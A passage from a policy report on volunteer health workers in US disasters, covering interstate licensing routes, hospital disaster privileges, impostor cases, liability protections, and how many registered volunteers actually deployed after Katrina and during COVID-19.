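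Something similar happened to a 113-bed mobile hospital from North Carolina. The federal government had paid millions of dollars to develop it for this kind of disaster, but it sat on a gravel lot 70 miles north of New Orleans for several days because Louisiana officials would not let it into the city. One of its surgeons called the delay "mind-boggling". The cause given in the account is red tape in general, so licensing may not have been the main obstacle.

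#### Louisiana's changing rules

Louisiana relaxed its licensing rules but kept some control over who came. In *Medical Professionals Must Be Appropriately Licensed to Work in Hurricane Katrina Relief* (2005), issued on 12 September, two weeks after landfall, the Louisiana Department of Health reminded volunteers that it would give assignments only to people whose licences it had checked itself. Volunteers could register online, and the department had made the process much faster than usual. A Maryland nurse who came independently might still have faced another check, even if her own state had already confirmed her licence.

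A separate order from the governor suspended the licence requirement for people who sent the state a copy of their licence and photo identification. According to the Louisiana Law Blog, it applied retroactively to 2 September. That protected doctors who had already started work, but it came too late to help anyone who had stayed at home in the first days for fear of breaking the law. The governor renewed the order several times, and the Louisiana Department of Health and Hospitals' *Licensing Requirements Reinstated for Out-of-State Medical Professionals* (2005) gave its final expiry date as 31 December.

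#### What GAO found

GAO interviewed officials from 45 federal, state and local agencies and offices, and concluded that EMAC had worked well for small deployments but had not kept up with its growth. Licensing caused problems even for people the compact clearly covered. When an emergency medical team arrived in Mississippi under EMAC, state health officials made its members fill in extra licence applications, although Article V of the compact, which Mississippi had enacted, already gave them permission to work.

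Most of the delays that GAO describes were unrelated to licences. Louisiana asked for "search and rescue" teams without specifying whether it needed aircraft or dogs, and clearing up such requests could take three days or more. Two states waited several days to learn whether Louisiana or Mississippi wanted the teams they had offered. Officials in southern Mississippi did not know that teams from Florida and New York were coming, and the teams spent their first hours explaining how EMAC worked. The first firefighters in New Orleans had to find their own food and lodging.

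Most of the evidence that licensing rules delayed health workers consists of individual cases, many of them from the commission's argument for a new law. They show that delays happened, but not how often. GAO's findings suggest that even if every state had accepted every licence from the first day, many teams would still have arrived late or had nothing to do when they got there.

Some states responded by preparing their requests in advance. Florida agreed with North Carolina on the use of military aircraft to evacuate patients from the Florida Keys, so it would not have to search for planes and negotiate terms during a hurricane. Louisiana arranged for Arkansas to send security staff and for Oklahoma to help distribute supplies. These plans specified how many people would come, where they would arrive, who would meet them and where they would sleep. EMAC's members now routinely prepare similar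 packages.

### The uniform act

The Uniform Law Commission consists of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft laws that every state can adopt. After Katrina, it skipped its usual practice of considering a draft at two annual meetings and approved most of the Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act in July 2006. It added sections on liability and compensation for injury in 2007.

The act removes the need for a state to request each volunteer. Once a state that has adopted it declares an emergency, a health worker licensed in another state can practise there as if licensed locally. She must be on a suitable registry, be in good standing with her licensing board, and work for a host such as a hospital, shelter or relief organisation. The commission wanted the law to work automatically when telephones were down and officials were busy.

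Suitable registries include ESAR-VHP, the Medical Reserve Corps, and lists run by licensing boards, professional associations, relief organisations and large hospitals. Before a volunteer treats anyone, the registry must be able to confirm that she has a valid licence and is in good standing. It must also accept applications during an emergency, so a nurse could sign up after a hurricane and still qualify, as long as she registered before starting work. The commission preferred people to register early, but it expected a very large disaster to need more volunteers than had registered in advance.

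Volunteers have to follow the rules of both the state where they mainly work and the state where they volunteer. In the commission's example, a nurse works mainly in Illinois, where she needs a physician's involvement to prescribe drugs. She also has a licence in Arkansas, where she doesn't. If she volunteers in Louisiana, she can't prescribe independently, even if Louisiana allows its own nurses to, because she can't do so in Illinois.

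The act has other safeguards. It doesn't protect a volunteer if any state has suspended, revoked or restricted her licence for misconduct. The receiving state can limit which professions may come, where they work and for how long, or decide that it needs no volunteers. Hosts can turn anyone away, and hospitals keep their own rules on privileges. But nobody has to contact the registry before putting a volunteer to work. The commission strongly recommends doing so but left it optional because it might be impossible in a disaster.

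#### Which states have adopted it

According to Lopez and colleagues, 13 states, including Indiana and Utah, had adopted the act by 2013, as had the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Maine and Washington have since joined them, bringing the total to at least 17 jurisdictions (Maine Legislature, *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act*; Washington State Legislature, *ESSB 5990*, 2018). The Source on Healthcare's *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* dates Colorado's version to 2017, which would make the total 18 if Colorado was not already one of the 13.

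The act is also less uniform than its name suggests, because states have often changed it to fit their existing laws. Indiana, for example, left out the sections on liability and compensation and relied on its own emergency law instead. A volunteer still has to find out what protection she would have in each state.

California considered adopting the act in 2026, and the objections help explain why other states have held back. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1558* (2026) questioned how the act would work alongside EMAC, which already recognises licences from other states. The state's medical board objected that a registry would not have to check whether California had previously refused or revoked a volunteer's licence. It also thought the act defined volunteers too broadly, because the definition includes people who are paid. The nursing board would support the bill only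 if it tied each volunteer to a particular workplace and required someone to report the volunteer's location. CalMatters' *AB 1558* (2026) records that a committee held the bill back in May.

Many states probably see little need for the act because they have their own laws. A 2008 survey of state medical boards, summarised by ASPR TRACIE, found that 32 states and the District of Columbia had laws for licensing volunteer physicians in a disaster. Nineteen of these states and the District exempted volunteers from the normal licensing process, while the other 13 offered a faster one. The remaining 18 states did neither. There was also disagreement over liability. Some advocates for injured patients told the commission that volunteers would come even without protection from liability, and that it was unfair to take away patients' right to compensation. The commission found too little data to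 settle the question and offered states a choice between two versions of the liability rules.

### The Nurse Licensure Compact

Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, which most states have joined, a nurse who lives in a member state can get a single licence that is valid in all the others. She must meet the same requirements as nurses in other member states, including a fingerprint-based criminal record check. She can then work across state lines in an ordinary job or from the first morning of an emergency, without anyone having to request her or declare an emergency.

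The Nurse Licensure Compact covers registered nurses and practical nurses, who have less training, but not the advanced work of a nurse practitioner. The nurse practitioner from Philadelphia could not use it to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs in another state. It also does not apply in states that have not joined. ASPR TRACIE called it the closest thing in health care to a portable licence, but noted that member states attached conditions, including delays, fees and their own checks.

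The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact helps physicians get a separate licence from each state more quickly. By 2019, 24 states had passed laws to join it. About 80 per cent of US physicians meet its criteria. To prepare for a disaster this way, a doctor has to guess which states might need her and apply to them in advance.

### The licence waivers of 2020

In 2007, officials told GAO they doubted that EMAC would work in a pandemic. They said states would be reluctant to send people into a contaminated area and would want to keep them at home in case the disease spread. They also expected few workers to volunteer, and a state cannot force them to go.

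In 2020 governors across the country waived some of their states' licensing rules, as Louisiana's governor had done after Katrina. A waiver lets health workers come without waiting for their home state to send them. It can also cover private hospital staff without making them state employees. But a governor has to write it during the emergency, and volunteers have to learn its terms, which can differ from state to state.

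On 4 March 2020, California's governor allowed medical workers from other states to practise there without a California licence. They still needed approval from the director of the state's Emergency Medical Services Authority, which also runs its volunteer registry, but this check was simpler than a full licence application. About 20,000 came during the three-year emergency.

### Speed and checking

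| Route | What must happen before she can work | Who checks her licence | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMAC | A declared emergency, a request and a signed agreement | Usually the state that sends her | Private volunteers, unless their state makes them its own |
| Uniform act | A declared emergency and registration | The registry | Anyone unregistered, and anyone going to a state without the act |
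| Nurse Licensure Compact | Nothing further, once she has the licence | Her home state's nursing board | Other professions, and nurses from or going to non-member states |
| Governor's waiver | A declared emergency and an order | Whoever the order names | Whoever the order does not cover |

For a registered nurse moving between member states, the Nurse Licensure Compact is both faster and more thorough than the alternatives. She needs no further permission when an emergency happens, and her criminal record has been checked, which ESAR-VHP doesn't require. This is possible because the nursing board does its work before the emergency. But nurses and states have to join beforehand, and the receiving state may not know she is there.

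The uniform act could be almost as fast for a much wider range of professions. But it depends heavily on the registries, some of which need to confirm only that a volunteer is licensed and in good standing. A state that adopts the act relies on checks by organisations it has never inspected. That is reasonable if the shelter would otherwise have no health workers, but less attractive if the state could get the same people through EMAC a day or two later.

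EMAC takes longer because two governments have to agree on who is coming, what they will do and who pays. This should mean fewer surprises for the host state, although in 2005 these details often failed to reach the counties where people were going. A waiver can be as strict or as loose as the governor chooses. If volunteers need to provide only a copy of a licence, the process is quick but easier to abuse. If officials have to approve every person, a queue can form when those officials are busiest.

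California's nursing board found that it needed to know where nurses from outside California were working, as well as whether they had a licence. The state recorded each of these nurses' workplaces during the pandemic, so when a patient complained, the board could find the nurse and investigate. As the emergency permission came to an end, the board could also tell the nurses and their employers when the nurses would need a California licence to keep working.

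## Permission to work inside a particular hospital

Even if the nurse practitioner from Philadelphia had the highest credential level and New York's permission to practise, a Manhattan hospital could still turn her away, because each hospital grants its own privileges.

### How hospitals grant privileges in ordinary times

A hospital normally finishes its checks before a new practitioner sees a patient. The practitioner applies for privileges, which are permission to do particular kinds of work, and the hospital confirms her licence and training and reviews her record. The existing medical staff make a recommendation, and the hospital's governing body decides. The Joint Commission's (2025) standards for 2026 require hospitals to select practitioners on character, competence, training, experience and judgment. A hospital may not grant privileges solely because someone holds a specialist certificate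 or belongs to a professional society.

Getting this permission commonly takes weeks or months, and hospitals still make mistakes. In 2025 the Joint Commission carried out 2,076 hospital inspections and found problems with medical-staff rules in 973 of them. Credential checks were among the most frequent problems, according to slides from the Joint Commission (2026).

A registry can supply some of the facts for this decision, but the hospital has to make it, since even Level 1 rests on another hospital's judgement. Relias Media's *Easing barriers to states helping each other in emergencies* points out that EMAC does not compel private health organisations to give anyone privileges.

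A hospital can decide never to use volunteers in a disaster. Under the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, it only has to record that decision in its plan. Federal rules for Medicare hospitals require a policy on volunteers "or other emergency staffing strategies", so a hospital could plan to call in off-duty staff and people from its other sites instead.

### The emergency rule

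The Joint Commission's first emergency rule, issued in 2002, allowed but did not require a hospital's chief executive, its medical staff president or someone they chose to grant privileges immediately, according to Relias Media's *New privileging standard addresses emergencies*. The rule covered only practitioners who work independently, mainly physicians. Robert Wise, a Joint Commission vice president, later conceded in Relias Media's *New standards coming for disaster volunteers* that this was too narrow, because a hospital can't keep running without nurses. A 2006 revision added other licensed staff.

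The Joint Commission's current wording took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when a hospital has activated its emergency operations plan and can't meet its patients' needs. The hospital must then do three things for each volunteer practitioner:

1. Verify and record who the volunteer is.
2. Oversee the care that the volunteer gives.
3. Confirm the licence with the body that issued it, as soon as the immediate situation is under control or within 72 hours of the volunteer's arrival.

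If the hospital can't confirm the licence within 72 hours, it must record why. It must also have decided in advance who may grant these privileges. The rule predates 2026, when the Joint Commission cut and rearranged its standards and moved it, with its wording unchanged, into a chapter for requirements that go beyond federal regulation (Joint Commission, 2025).

The rule doesn't specify what counts as proof of identity. The list that hospitals use comes from guidance, the Joint Commission's *Emergency Management*, last updated in 2022. A volunteer needs a government photo identity document, such as a driving licence or passport, and one of the following:

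- a photo card from a health care organisation that shows her profession
- a current licence to practise
- confirmation of the licence from the body that issued it
- a card from the Medical Reserve Corps, ESAR-VHP, a federal disaster medical team or a similar group
- proof that a government body has authorised her to treat patients in the disaster
- the word of a practitioner with privileges at the hospital, or of a staff member, who knows that she can do the work

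The guidance is inconsistent about nurse practitioners. It includes advanced practice nurses among the people who can receive disaster privileges, but lists nurse practitioners, who are advanced practice nurses, among the staff who come under separate requirements. Which rule applies probably depends on how independently state law and the hospital let nurse practitioners work. The hospital assigns registered nurses their duties under its general staffing plan, without granting them privileges.

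### Starting under supervision

In an emergency, a volunteer can treat patients before anyone has confirmed her licence with the state. The Iroquois Healthcare Association's *Emergency Volunteer Management Planning Considerations and Resources for Hospitals* (2017) lists the steps in that order: register the volunteer, check her identification, process her request for privileges, and then start primary source verification.

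Supervision makes up for some of the missing checks. A staff physician who works beside a volunteer may see within an hour that he can't read an X-ray, which no licence search would reveal. The staff can also see how he copes with pressure, which the registries don't measure. Under the guidance, the hospital has to use this oversight to decide within 72 hours whether he keeps his privileges. Until then, it can limit the risk by starting him on work such as stitching wounds with a colleague nearby, and not letting him operate alone, since a surgeon's mistake may be impossible to undo.

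But supervision takes time from the staff the hospital is short of. Timothy Seay, who directed a group of emergency physicians in Houston, said in *JCAHO changes standards for credentials in a disaster* (2006) that overseeing volunteers was the main extra burden the revised rules put on emergency department leaders. The hospital gains a lot if one staff physician can supervise five volunteers, but it may gain nothing on the first day if each volunteer needs their own supervisor.

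The rule requires hospitals to confirm only a volunteer's licence and no other credential, and the Joint Commission lets volunteers keep their disaster privileges for as long as the hospital is operating under its emergency plan. That is easy to defend for a week after an earthquake, but in a pandemic a volunteer could work for months without the scrutiny that every permanent colleague went through. The Joint Commission does advise hospitals to review periodically how many volunteers they still need and in which specialties.

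### Impostors

People have fooled hospitals that had far more time to check them than a disaster would allow. EMS1 describes a man in Baton Rouge who used fake credentials, including a forged letter assigning him to a training post, to get a resident physician's badge. He then had full access to several other hospitals in the area and treated an unknown number of patients. Because his badge was real, it could have served in a disaster as the second proof on the Joint Commission's list. A search of the state's licence records would probably have exposed him.

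A licence check might not have exposed a man arrested in Virginia. Becker's Hospital Review's *DOJ* summarises the indictment, which alleges that he applied to medical staffing companies using the personal details and licence numbers of real physicians, and that he treated nearly two dozen patients. Anyone who looked up those numbers would have found a physician with a valid licence. In such a case, a hospital needs evidence that the applicant is the person named on the licence. Sometimes a colleague can provide it. In Florida, a man allegedly tried to get a nursing job with someone else's licence and identity, but the hiring manager apparently knew him from an earlier job and reported him, according to HealthExec's *Florida man arrested on suspicion of being a fake nurse*.

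Other impostors have relied largely on clothes. In January 2018, security at a San Diego hospital found a man in the doctors' lounge wearing scrubs and a white coat with the hospital's logo. The Los Angeles Times' *Man is accused of impersonating a Harvard-trained doctor at a San Diego* (2018) reports that he could not produce any credentials, and police arrested him. In Corpus Christi, Texas, a 17-year-old reportedly spent $41 on scrubs in March 2022, went to a hospital's human resources office and said he was a physician assistant who needed a badge. The usual staff were out, and a volunteer coordinator was covering the desk. The teenager hung around hospitals for nearly a month, according to *17-year-old Imposter Gains Access to Two Hospital*.

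None of these five was a disaster volunteer, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many impostors turn up after a hurricane. The Corpus Christi case comes closest to disaster conditions, because someone was covering a job they didn't normally do. The Virginia case matters most for registries, because a registry could also match a stolen name to a genuine licence.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

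If a volunteer injures a patient, the patient might sue her, the hospital that accepted her or the organisation that sent her. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Response* (2011) calls the laws that protect volunteers a "patchwork". Most of them protect against claims of ordinary negligence, meaning a failure to take adequate care, but generally not against claims of gross negligence or deliberate harm.

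The main federal law is the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which protects people who volunteer for nonprofit organisations and governments. It has several gaps:

- It doesn't cover someone who volunteers for a for-profit hospital.
- If the work requires a licence, the volunteer must have one in the state where the harm occurred. A volunteer from another state could therefore lose the protection unless that state recognises her licence or waives the requirement.
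- It doesn't protect the hospital, which a patient can still sue.
- It doesn't stop the hospital from suing its own volunteer.

Every state also has a volunteer protection law, some of which are more generous, and a "Good Samaritan" law, originally meant for a doctor who stops to help a stranger. Good Samaritan laws don't suit hospital shifts well, since some apply only at the scene of an accident or emergency. In 2011, Louisiana's Good Samaritan law covered only medical staff with a Louisiana licence.

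A declared emergency can bring further protection, but this also depends on the state. When the Congressional Research Service compared state laws, Kansas protected volunteer workers during an emergency, while Mississippi's emergency law covered only state employees and agents. After Katrina, Louisiana's governor solved the problem by declaring medical volunteers from other states to be Louisiana state employees.

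Government status is probably the safest arrangement for volunteers. The federal health secretary can appoint health professionals as temporary members of the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams when local services can't cope. Patients then generally have to claim against the federal government instead of the volunteer. This is also fairer to patients than immunity alone, because the government can still compensate them. EMAC similarly treats a state's own officers and employees as agents of the state they are helping.

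Congress filled some of the gaps for a time. The CARES Act of March 2020 protected volunteer health professionals licensed in any state from most lawsuits over care they gave in response to COVID-19. That protection ended with the federal public health emergency in May 2023, so volunteers in other disasters have to rely on the older laws, and states may have changed some of those since 2011.

Workers' compensation covers a volunteer's injuries only if someone counts as her employer, which could be the state that sent her, the state that received her or a hospital in either. Some states, but not all, have laws that make volunteers state employees during a declared emergency. Chris Logan of the National Governors Association argued in Relias Media's article that when those laws don't apply because nobody has declared an emergency, the hospital that granted the privileges should count as the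 employer. A volunteer who arrives uninvited may have only her own insurance.

These laws do more to encourage volunteers than to reassure hospitals, which may still have to pay for a stranger's mistake.

### Two physicians at the same hospital

After an earthquake, two emergency physicians walk into a hospital in their own state. The hospital has activated its emergency plan and has more patients than its staff can treat. The first physician is at Level 1 and shows a driving licence and a registry card. The second never registered, and he has a driving licence and knows his medical licence number but has no other documents.

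The first physician already has what the Joint Commission's list requires. The second doesn't, because a licence number alone doesn't prove that he is licensed, but a clerk can look it up on the medical board's website. If the board's record shows a current licence in his name, he meets the requirement too. When the internet is working, the registry card saves perhaps five minutes.

Registration may only have postponed the hospital's checks. The hospital still has to confirm the registered physician's licence within 72 hours. The guidance lets it rely on a check by another Medicare-certified organisation, such as her usual hospital, but doesn't mention checks by a state registry. For now, the unregistered physician has the more recent licence check, since the registry may have last checked the registered physician's licence months ago.

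The card helps more when many people arrive at once. If each search takes five minutes, 200 unregistered volunteers would need almost 17 hours of clerks' time. It helps even more when the power or the network is down, because the hospital could accept her card but couldn't look up his number. The hospital also knows from her level that she currently works in a hospital, whereas he might have retired years ago and kept his licence. Somebody would have to phone his employer to find out, and the employer might not answer after an earthquake.

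Both physicians then need a decision from someone who can grant disaster privileges, and a colleague to show them round and supervise them. The registry doesn't speed up either step. If only the chief medical officer can grant privileges and is busy in the operating theatre, both physicians have to wait.

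## Did advance checking shorten deployment?

No published study appears to have compared the deployment times of volunteers whom a registry had checked in advance with those of volunteers who had not been checked beforehand, in the same emergency or very similar ones. We would need that comparison to settle whether advance checking shortens deployment. There is a fair amount of evidence on how many volunteers answer a call and how many end up working, but hardly any of it records how long they took.

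Such a study would be hard to do well. People who register in advance are probably more eager than average and may have more free time, so they might arrive sooner even if their state had checked nothing. A fair comparison would match volunteers by profession, distance and the kind of place that took them on. Anecdotes don't help much because the circumstances differed. The unregistered physicians who reached the World Trade Center so quickly were already nearby, while Maryland's standby volunteers had to wait for a request before they could leave for Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina.

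The federal government came close to collecting the right figures. Law Insider's *Volunteer Management* reprints one measure for federal preparedness grants, the percentage of volunteers deployed "within the requested timeframe". Guidance from CDC, the federal disease control agency, also lists a measure for volunteer management. No results appear to have been made public. Even public results would have shown only what share of volunteers met a deadline, and a state could score well by requesting people a week ahead.

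The government did time health department staff. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2013) reports that the average time grant recipients took to assemble their emergency staff fell from 35 minutes in 2007 to 31 minutes in 2011. The departments could call on these staff directly, so the figures don't measure how quickly volunteers assemble. GAO also found that HHS kept changing its measures and had set few targets, which made progress hard to judge. The grant programs GAO examined included the one that pays for the state registries.

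### When an early check saves time

As an invented example, suppose that checking a nurse's credentials takes 48 hours, an agreement between two states takes 36 and her journey takes 24. The agreement and the journey together take 60 hours.

If clerks check the volunteer's credentials while officials negotiate and she travels, she can start after 60 hours. The clerks finish 12 hours before she arrives, so checking her months earlier would save no time. If officials won't begin negotiating until the clerks have finished, she needs 108 hours, and an early check saves 48. If officials negotiate during the check but won't let her leave until both are complete, the check delays her by only 12 hours, because she would have had to wait 36 hours for the agreement anyway.

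| Order of the steps | Checked after the request | Checked in advance | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alongside the agreement and journey | 60 hours | 60 hours | None |
| Check first, then agreement, then journey | 108 hours | 60 hours | 48 hours |
| Check alongside the agreement, then journey | 72 hours | 60 hours | 12 hours |

An early check therefore saves only the time everyone would otherwise have spent waiting for it. Deployments through EMAC probably resemble the second or third case, since the sending state must know whom it can offer before it signs. Deployments under the Joint Commission's emergency rule are closer to the first, because a volunteer can start work before the hospital has confirmed her licence.

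Checks also take longer when many people need them at once, so advance checking should help most when tens of thousands volunteer in the same week.

Some experience suggests that the other steps can take much longer than any check. The federal government has already verified the credentials of its disaster medical teams, whose members may practise in any state, so only packing and travel should delay them. Yet Iserson (2020), in *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce*, writes that in some cases they took at least 10 days to arrive and start operating, and blames red tape after the state's request. Iserson doesn't say how often this happened, but in those cases an early check was not enough to get the teams working quickly.

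### How a long list shrinks

Speed matters less if hardly anyone can come. The next example, also with invented numbers, starts with a registry of 10,000 people.

| Step | Share who remain | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | | 10,000 |
| Can be reached | 70% | 7,000 |
| Have the needed skill | 60% | 4,200 |
| Are free to come | 30% | 1,260 |
| Pass a recheck of their credentials | 80% | 1,008 |

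Together the steps remove nine people out of ten, though no single step looks disastrous. Better checking can do little about this. If the registry kept its records so current that everyone passed the recheck, the state would gain 252 people. Raising the share who are free from 30 to 45 per cent, perhaps by paying volunteers or promising shorter shifts, would add 504.

A real list may shrink further, because the people with the scarcest skills are often the least available. In a pandemic, every hospital needs intensive care nurses, including the hospitals that already employ them. A planner who applied the 30 per cent to those nurses would overestimate how many would be available.

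### Drills and surveys

Vermont has tested the middle of this calculation through quarterly drills that asked members of its Medical Reserve Corps units whether they could deploy. Clear Impact's *# of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) volunteers*, a public scorecard for the state's program, reports that about two-thirds replied and one-third of those were available. That is about 22 per cent of members, or 220 people if Vermont reached its target of 1,000. The scorecard's estimate of "over 350" looks like a mistake, since even a third of the whole membership would be only about 330.

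In the drills, people only had to say whether they were available, and nobody had to leave home. Some who said yes might have changed their minds when they heard where they were going, but some who ignored a drill might respond to a real disaster.

Mississippi asked about a specific deadline and got a lower figure. Its health department sent an anonymous online survey to every Medical Reserve Corps volunteer registered in September 2014. *Mississippi Medical Reserve Corps* (2017) reports that about 15 per cent of those surveyed said they could deploy within 24 hours. As factors in their decision, respondents most often cited the risk to their health (61 per cent), the length of the deployment (59 per cent) and security where they would work (55 per cent). Two-thirds said that a long deployment would hurt them financially. None of these obstacles concerns credentials. People who answer such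 a survey are likely to be more committed than those who ignore it, so the true share could be below 15 per cent.

Surveys of willingness produce much higher numbers. In a study of Florida health workers, *Assessment of community healthcare providers ability and willingness to respond to emergencies*, 84.5 per cent of physicians said they would respond to a high-risk bioterrorist attack in their own community, but only 53.6 per cent would respond elsewhere. Those who had taken part in training and drills were more willing. But a willing physician may still be busy with her own patients. A planner who applied the 84.5 per cent figure to Vermont would expect almost four times as many people as the drills found.

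Smartphone apps that send volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests offer a rough comparison. The task is short and close by, and the volunteer needs no host's permission, yet *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* cites a response rate of 23 per cent among users of one such app, PulsePoint. About a third of the people it alerted never received the message, mostly because they were away from their phones. The 70 per cent in the invented example may therefore be about right when a registry has to reach people immediately, although a nurse needed tomorrow has more time to see a message.

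### Hurricanes, fires and floods

Reports from real disasters show that volunteers came and did useful work, but they rarely show how soon the volunteers arrived. After Katrina, about 1,500 members of the Medical Reserve Corps went to the Gulf Coast and another 6,000 helped through their own units at home, according to Database of Health Workforce Innovations' *Medical reserve corps volunteers in disasters*. Other accounts suggest that closer to 600 travelled. By either count, far more members helped near home than went away.

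GAO looked at more recent disasters in an audit published in April 2025. It interviewed the leaders of 22 local units in six states and Puerto Rico, most of the state coordinators, and 31 volunteers. It chose places that had used volunteers during the pandemic and had also experienced a natural disaster. It warns that their experience may not be typical.

The most encouraging case is the Marshall Fire, which destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021. Volunteers had very little notice, but the local units were already working together on the pandemic and moved people to the fire shelters. Unit leaders credited this to an established way of working that the volunteers knew. The units had presumably checked credentials too, but months of practice seem to have mattered more.

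Elsewhere the obstacles were mostly practical. When wildfires devastated the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023, its unit had no leader, so volunteers filled the role and units on other islands sent people, one of them until October. When Hurricane Fiona cut off electricity in Puerto Rico in 2022, volunteers who could not get messages had to rely on meeting places agreed beforehand. Many were also dealing with damage to their own homes and lives. During Vermont's floods of 2023, some towns were inaccessible, so volunteers helped where they could get through. In Puerto Rico, agreeing on meeting places in advance may have saved more time than checking licences.

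### New York and California in 2020

The pandemic was the largest test of whether states could put volunteers to work. New York and California opened new lists in the spring of 2020 and had to do most of their checking after the emergency had begun. Their programs therefore show what happens without advance checking, and at which point volunteers dropped out.

#### New York

By 1 April at least 82,000 people had joined New York's reserve, but few had started work (PBS NewsHour, *Call for virus volunteers yields army of health care workers*, 2020). By 7 April, close to the worst of the outbreak, the list had grown to 89,456 people, and only 7,000 of them, or 8 per cent, had an assignment (Babb, *‘I want to help, it’s frustrating’*, 2020).

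Licence checks don't seem to have held up the rest of the volunteers. The state's database checked professional licences automatically, but each hospital then had to ask for people, choose them, train them and decide their shifts and pay. George Weinhouse, a 67-year-old retired anaesthesiologist, sent in his credentials and offered to do anything, including paperwork. Weeks later he was still checking his email ten times a day. State officials told Babb that hospitals wanted some specialties more than others, and some officials thought it was good to have more volunteers than the hospitals needed.

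But at least one hospital needed more people than it had. Jess Schneider, a nurse, drove 38 hours from Idaho to start work at a Manhattan hospital on 30 March, then waited a week for her first shift. When she started, each nurse had about a dozen patients, compared with about four in her earlier jobs. On her third day, she waited almost 90 minutes for instructions. This is only one case, but it is one of the few with known dates, and the hospital had accepted her before the delay began.

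By 30 April the list had reached 96,000 people, and the state had connected more than 12,000 of them, about one in eight, with hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities. Thompson (2020), in *Most enlistees not eligible to join California Health Corps*, reports that officials could not say how many of those connected were being used by the facilities.

Hospitals had other ways to find staff. NYC Health + Hospitals, which runs the city's public hospitals, set out to sign up 2,000 volunteer clinicians. It drew on the Medical Reserve Corps and the state's list, but also wrote to medical societies and recruited people directly. It also relied heavily on its existing staff, who already had badges and knew the computer system. *Staffing Up for the Surge* (Keeley, Jiminez and Jackson, 2020) describes how NYC Health + Hospitals moved staff to where patients needed them and trained 20,000 staff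 members within two months.

#### California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, launched the California Health Corps on 30 March 2020 to staff at least 50,000 additional hospital beds (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom Announces California Health Corps*, 2020). Members were called volunteers, but the state paid them when they worked. In the first two days 34,000 people signed up, and the total soon reached 93,000.

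According to state figures that Thompson obtained, about 60,000 of the 93,000 had no valid licence for their profession, and another 20,000 or so never filled in the application, even after a reminder. By 1 May about 10,500 people had reached the final review, and the state had cleared 4,900 of them.

The first 233 members had been on duty since 20 April, three weeks after the launch, at a Sacramento sports arena that the state had turned into an emergency hospital. They had no patients, because California's early restrictions had kept hospital admissions far below the forecast. The arena eventually treated nine people in ten weeks. Three weeks is a real deployment time, but faster checking would only have brought the staff sooner to a hospital with no patients.

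Patients did overwhelm California's hospitals the following winter, when the corps might have been most useful. By then 95,000 people had expressed interest, about 4,600 had qualified and 850 had joined. On 9 January 2021 only 14 members were working, according to KTVU's *California is desperate, but volunteer health corps dwindles* (2021). The state had about a third of the 3,000 temporary medical workers it wanted.

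The program did better than the figure of 14 suggests. The state had sent about 300 members to long-term care homes early in the pandemic, used 450 during the summer and sent 530 to hospitals and nursing homes in the autumn. Some people may have served more than once, so these numbers can't be added together. But the autumn group alone was more than 60 per cent of the 850 who joined. California could send a large share of the people who had qualified and committed themselves, at least for a while.

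The corps had emptied by January for several reasons. Joanne Spetz, who studies the health workforce at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out that clinics had reopened, students had gone back to class and travelling nurses had taken jobs in other states. The hospitals' association said some members lacked the advanced training hospitals then needed. A retired physician who had served at the arena said he had since received only mass emails, though the state said its staff made personal appeals every day.

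California's queue caused delays. The Emergency Medical Services Authority reported that the rush of applicants had overwhelmed it while its staff were busy with other parts of the response. The agency already ran a registry of checked volunteers. If more of the licensed applicants had joined it before 2020, the agency could have spent less of April sorting them. It would also have had a realistic count from the start, instead of a total that turned out to be 95 per cent unusable.

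Most of the help that winter came from outside the corps. By 20 January 2021 the state had deployed nearly 3,500 medical personnel, including National Guard members, federal teams, contract staff and corps members, according to Cal OES's *State of California Deploys Additional 230 Personnel to Enhance COVID-19 Response Efforts* (2021). Hospitals in New York also turned to temporary workers more often than to volunteers. Agency nurses need licence checks and badges too, but they have contracts and have already agreed to come.

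### The Medical Reserve Corps in the pandemic

The Medical Reserve Corps should have had an advantage, because its units existed before the pandemic and knew at least some of their members. Iserson counted about 100 of its roughly 850 units working on Covid-19 by late March 2020. According to GAO, more than 80 per cent of units sent out volunteers at some point that year.

This is a much better record than either state's new list, but it counts units, not people. A unit that sent one volunteer for one afternoon counts the same as a unit that ran a vaccination site for months. Some deployments were very small, such as one GAO describes in which a unit sent four volunteers a day to a drive-through testing site for three days. Some individuals did far more, such as the volunteer who worked at 70 vaccination clinics. Without a national count of individuals who served, nobody can compare the Corps's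 response rate with New York's 8 per cent.

| Program | Signed up or enrolled | Placed or at work |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 7 April 2020 | 89,456 | 7,000 with an assignment |
| New York, 30 April 2020 | 96,000 | More than 12,000 connected to a facility |
| California, 1 May 2020 | 93,000 | 233 on duty |
| California, autumn 2020 | About 95,000 | 530 sent to hospitals and nursing homes |
| Medical Reserve Corps, 2020 | About 175,000 | Number of people unknown; over 80% of units sent someone |

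The Corps also had easier jobs to fill. Its members answered telephones, traced contacts, delivered food and helped at testing and vaccination sites. Unit leaders in four of the seven places GAO studied said some activities, such as mass vaccination clinics, would have been impossible without the volunteers. A health department running its own vaccination clinic both organises and hosts the volunteers, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital to take them.

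Units also had not checked all of these people in advance. Leaders in all seven places told GAO that membership rose substantially after the pandemic began, and most of the volunteers GAO interviewed had joined in 2020 or 2021. One unit in Illinois grew from 200 members to about 2,000. Unit leaders complained that applying through the state registry was cumbersome and that checking licences was a burden in states whose registry could not do it automatically. Some needed help from health department staff to get through the applications. People who joined during the emergency had to complete the additional registry step before they could start.

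Some units had also waived training that members normally had to finish first. When they reinstated it, some volunteers left. The Illinois unit was back to about 220 members by the time GAO spoke to it.

#### Records that nobody had updated

Those swings should have shown up in the Corps's national records. Units must report their membership to ASPR at least every 90 days, but GAO found that 281 of 678 units, or 41 per cent, had the same number of volunteers on record every year from 2020 to 2023. As of July 2024, the counts for 540 of 748 units had no date showing when they were last updated. ASPR could not tell whether those units had stayed the same size or had stopped reporting.

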